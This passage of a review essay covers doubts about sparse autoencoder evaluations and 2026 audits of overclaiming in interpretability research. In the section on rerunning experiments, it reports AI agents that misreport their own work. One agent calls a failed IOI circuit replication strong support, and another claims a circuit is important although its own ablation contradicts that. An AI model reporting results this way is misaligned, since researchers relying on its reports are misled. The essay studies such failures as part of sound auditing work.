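Researchers mostly judge SAEs by how well a language model can explain their latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how a network that has learned nothing would score. They made randomized copies of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread, and in others they randomized everything except the embedding and unembedding matrices. They also used the models' weights from before training.

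They trained SAEs on all of these and had a language model write an explanation for 100 latents from each. The language model was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. For the largest network, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. A control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

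The control suggests that an SAE can score well by learning latents for individual tokens. Even in a randomized network, "dog" produces similar activations wherever it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for "dog" that is easy to explain. A good score shows that someone can describe when a latent is active, but not that the network learned to compute it. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent, they found that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents from randomized models mostly responded to one or a few.

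They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The scores of trained and random models did differ at smaller sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between their one-layer transformer and a random one. Their check was sound for that model, but the result did not carry over to larger ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and fixed either the directions of the SAE's latents or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones.

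| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result shows that these three tests can't be used to determine whether an SAE has found the model's own features. It does not show that learned directions are worthless, because only parts of the SAEs were random and training could adapt the rest to them. Five years earlier, the BERT study had similarly found that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

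### Simple baselines

Even without a list of true features to check latents against, researchers can test whether SAEs are useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and mainly Gemma 2-9B. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

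An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so it cannot add information to them. Its latents could still help a probe if they are closer to real concepts, because the probe would then need fewer examples to find the relevant latent. So the researchers also tried conditions where ordinary probes should struggle: as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, up to half of the training labels randomly flipped, and test texts that differ from the training texts.

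With many SAEs to choose from, one will often beat the baseline on the test data by luck. For most conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and then compared the test results.

With plenty of data, the SAE probe performed best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce, classes were uneven or labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because the researchers had translated them, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

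Labels on the latents did help a little. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to objects in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the latent for living rooms, performance on the altered texts rose by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They replicated their core results on Llama-3.1-8B. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported that SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, this time at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and said it would give SAE research lower priority.

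SAE latents are also used for steering, where a researcher raises a latent's activation to make the model write about the concept it represents. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal. They argue that the benchmark understated how well SAEs perform, because the outcome depends heavily on which latent is picked and how it is labelled. When they picked and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method used as the reference. Latents picked using only the interpretability parts of the procedure also had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels.

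This is good evidence that the steering failure came partly from bad labels, and that SAEs contain better latents than the first test used. But the best results need labelled examples of the concept, which a baseline like LoRA also needs. The reply therefore shows that SAEs can nearly match such baselines on this task, but not that they are preferable.

### Concepts that nobody listed

Defenders of SAEs argue more generally that probing and steering are the wrong tests. In both, the researcher already knows the concept and has examples of it, so a method that learns directly from those examples should do better. SAEs are useful, in their view, because they produce candidate concepts nobody had thought of. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAEs, cites a position paper that recommends using them "to discover unknowns".

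Some results support this. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study that used SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier, and another that found undesirable features in a model trained to predict human preferences. They note that each such study examines a single example in detail, with baselines of varying quality.

They also tried using SAEs for discovery. Latents revealed accidental patterns and wrong labels in some of their datasets, but simple methods without SAEs then achieved similar results. This comparison covers only flaws in datasets, and discovering an unexpected concept inside a model may be harder without SAEs. Absorption matters less for discovery, because someone looking for ideas can tolerate a latent that misses some cases, provided they test the idea separately.

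Other researchers have changed how SAEs are trained. The original penalty also pushes the activations of useful latents towards zero, which harms the reconstruction. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the most active latents, and JumpReLU SAEs by ignoring activations below a learned threshold. Both are still trained to use few latents, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in both. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines also remained competitive with several SAE designs. Chanin and colleagues suggest training methods that take hierarchies of features into account, but did not test any.

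The conjecture that a large enough dictionary would find a model's true features is *contradicted* for the kinds of SAE tested so far. The clearest evidence is the toy experiment, where the method failed to recover known features even with the right number of latents. In language models, larger dictionaries made absorption worse. The claim that SAE features are better units of analysis than neurons is *disputed*. Many latents have labels that people can understand, and some have the effects their labels predict, but randomized networks and partly random SAEs give similar scores, so the usual evidence for the claim is weak.

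## How often published claims exceed their evidence

A list of claims that later tests weakened cannot show how often claims fail, because it leaves out how many claims were made in total. Famous cases are probably unrepresentative too, since researchers mostly retest claims that others rely on, and a retest that agrees with the original attracts less attention. Three audits from 2026 instead started with a set of papers or projects and applied the same questions to each.

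### Comparing a claim's wording with its method

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They rated each claim's method and wording separately, on a scale based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions.

| Rung | Question | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observational | Do A and B occur together? | Probes, attention patterns | "correlates with", "predicts" |
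| 2. Interventional | Does changing A change B? | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this input, would B have been different if A had been? | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. The gap is two rungs when researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" sentiment, and one rung when they patch activations and write that they have found "the circuit".

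Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap between claim and evidence, 23 of them a gap of two rungs. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so a lack of space in abstracts does not explain it. The rate averaged 64% in the 16 papers on finding circuits and 35% in the seven on practical applications.

Claude Opus 4.5 first extracted and rated the claims under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus, then rated the same claims with a fixed prompt. The share of claims they rated as having a gap averaged 51%, ranging from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus's share was 41.9%, 11.6 percentage points lower than in its first rating.

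Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for both the wording and the gap. They had decided beforehand that alpha should exceed 0.6 for method and wording, and the wording ratings fell short. All seven models agreed on whether a claim had a gap in only 48% of cases. The models learned from much of the same literature, so they could agree and still be wrong.

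The rate depends heavily on a few common words. The methods behind 36 claims were on the first rung and those behind the other 150 were on the second, so every claim that used a third-rung word had a gap. One of those words is "encodes", which many researchers use to mean only that a probe can read something from the activations. The checklist for authors in Joshi and colleagues' paper lists "X encodes Y" as a first-rung claim. The raters gave "may encode" the same rung as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%.

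A gap does not mean that the finding is wrong, and Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One paper in their training examples for the raters had gaps of one or two rungs because it claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, but several groups have since replicated its findings. They don't name the paper, but the description fits the work on modular addition. If that is the paper, its findings replicated well but turned out to apply to fewer networks than it first seemed.

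A claim can also go wrong when its wording matches its evidence. The faithfulness score of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is correctly described as the result of an intervention, but it changes with the ablation method.

Joshi and colleagues also searched for replications of each claim and recorded whether the replications succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, but their paper gives no totals. Those totals could show whether claims with a gap fail to replicate more often than others, and so whether a gap is a useful warning sign.

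### Looking for unstated assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. An identification assumption is a condition under which an experimental result supports a particular causal claim. For example, a successful patch shows that a model uses a component only if the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway.

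One person coded ten well-known papers, including the ones on the IOI circuit, on SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet and on subspace patching.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Explicitly in 2, implicitly in 8 |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | In a dedicated section in 0, partly in 6, not at all in 4 |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption could be false? | Fully in 0, partly in 3, not at all in 7 |
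| Does a score such as faithfulness stand in for the assumptions? | Yes in 5, partly in 3, no in 2 |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were Makelov and colleagues' paper on subspace patching and a paper on the reliability of causal probing. Both are mainly criticisms of existing methods.

None of the ten papers has a section dedicated to its assumptions. Lin and Liu borrow this standard from econometrics, where papers that claim a causal effect normally begin by stating their assumptions. Interpretability never had this convention, and the result mostly confirms that.

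Some of the coding is also doubtful. The audit lists 10 patched attention heads for the IOI study, but the study's circuit has 26. It places the features from *Towards Monosemanticity* in GPT-2, but they came from a one-layer transformer. It records no test of assumptions for the IOI study, although that study's own completeness test exposed gaps in the circuit. Lin and Liu also fault the IOI study for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised only later. With a single coder and ten papers, a few such errors could change the counts noticeably.

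They then extended the audit to 30 papers, using two human coders who saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and general method. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but this is almost no evidence that the papers lacked one, because the coders did not see the main text.

The coders' judgments of whether scores stood in for assumptions are more informative, though imprecise. They found this in 19 of 30 papers if disagreements are settled in the papers' favour, and in 26 if they are settled the other way. The 19 include all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made authors in that area more careful. The coders agreed little more than chance would predict on how far papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26).

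Lin and Liu say that they chose the ten papers deliberately and that the audit does not estimate how common the problem is. The audit also does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, since an unstated assumption may be true. For example, the assumption about dormant pathways seems to hold for the position signal in GPT-2 small's residual stream.

### Rerunning the experiments

The first two audits judged what papers say. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, also ran the code. They examined 30 projects in three groups of ten:

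- attempts by an AI agent to replicate established results, such as the IOI circuit, induction heads and modular addition
- attempts by an AI agent to answer open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm
- code that human researchers had published with their papers, including the code for ROME.

Most of the sample is therefore the work of AI agents, and the audit is mainly evidence about them.

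A second agent, built on Claude Code, used a checklist to check whether each project's conclusions matched the recorded results, whether the code ran, whether a fresh attempt gave the same numbers, and whether the finding held in at least one new example or model. Three of the authors applied the same checklist, with each project reviewed by one person, and agreed with the agent on more than 80% of the items. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures the human reviewers found and reported another 51 they had missed.

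In the most striking case, an agent trying to replicate the IOI circuit produced one that kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that it slightly favored the wrong name on average. The agent still concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis it had been given. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published conclusion from its training data. The failure undermines the agent's report but not the original circuit, which other researchers have tested directly.

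In another project, on how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the agent's circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components, which contradicted the agent's claim that the circuit was important. None of the 20 agent projects reported adequate measures of uncertainty, such as error bars, while six of the ten human projects did.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures make the projects look worse than they were, because an item counted as failed if the agent failed it in any of three runs, and the reproducibility checks include ordinary faults such as missing packages, crashes and repeated code. On average, projects passed between 75% and 79% of the items on the whole checklist. A project with a 78% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would fail at least one 92%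 of the time.

Even a failure to reproduce a number can have a harmless explanation. In a project on how GPT-2 completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's outputs and the model's. The rerun found an overlapping circuit and a correlation of 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the rerun used all of them. The project failed because the two correlations differed by more than 5%, although the rerun's was higher.

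The human projects passed 78.9% of the checklist items, slightly more than the agents' projects. The faults Bai and colleagues describe in them are missing scripts for some reported experiments and a notebook file that would not open. These faults make a result harder to check, but they are not evidence that it is false. A project could also pass every item and still misinterpret its results, because the checklist cannot detect an alternative explanation that nobody tested.

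### Findings that held up

A fair count has to include published results that survived retests by other groups, such as the linear probes on Othello-GPT, the main steps of the IOI circuit and the importance of function-vector heads for few-shot learning. Critics can also confirm the measurements behind a claim they dispute, as Hase and colleagues did with ROME's edits.

A 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE features struggled to match a baseline in tests of factual knowledge, and Joshi and colleagues report that later evaluations agree.

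Mechanistic Validity's web page *Case Studies* grades 13 well-known claims on five kinds of validity. It rates two of them, the algorithm for modular addition and superposition in toy models, as validated within their scope. Induction heads come next, with evidence that "converges across multiple independent lenses". Seven more claims, including the IOI circuit, have good causal evidence with gaps, and the last three have little evidence beyond an initial identification.

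These grades reflect judgment as well as evidence. The page calls the two-head account of induction the gold standard for real models, yet that account did badly under causal scrubbing. A grader would rate the claim highly if the question were whether induction heads exist and copy tokens, but not if it were whether the two-head description is complete. The 13 claims are also a selection of famous ones, so the share in each category is weak evidence about the rest of the literature.

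### What a base rate would require

The available figures can be used to estimate how often claims are strongly worded, but not how often findings are false. On Joshi and colleagues' scale, roughly half of the claims in their sample use language that could imply more than the method shows, with individual raters' figures ranging from a third to two thirds. They did not choose the papers at random, so this rate may not hold for the whole field.

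Estimating how often findings are wrong would require a random sample of claims, a criterion for success fixed in advance, and new experiments on every claim, including the obscure ones. The closest attempt is *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI systems the main claims from 16 recent interpretability papers, without access to the papers or their code, and had the systems design and run their own tests. Three human experts and two language models then scored the work. The best system averaged 83% to 92% on the four parts of the human scoring.

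Those percentages measure the quality of the tests, not the share of claims that held. A test could score well even if its result differed from the paper's, provided that it came with a plausible explanation for the difference. A count of the claims that held would be more useful here, but 16 papers would still leave a wide margin of error. For example, if 12 of the 16 claims held and the papers were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.
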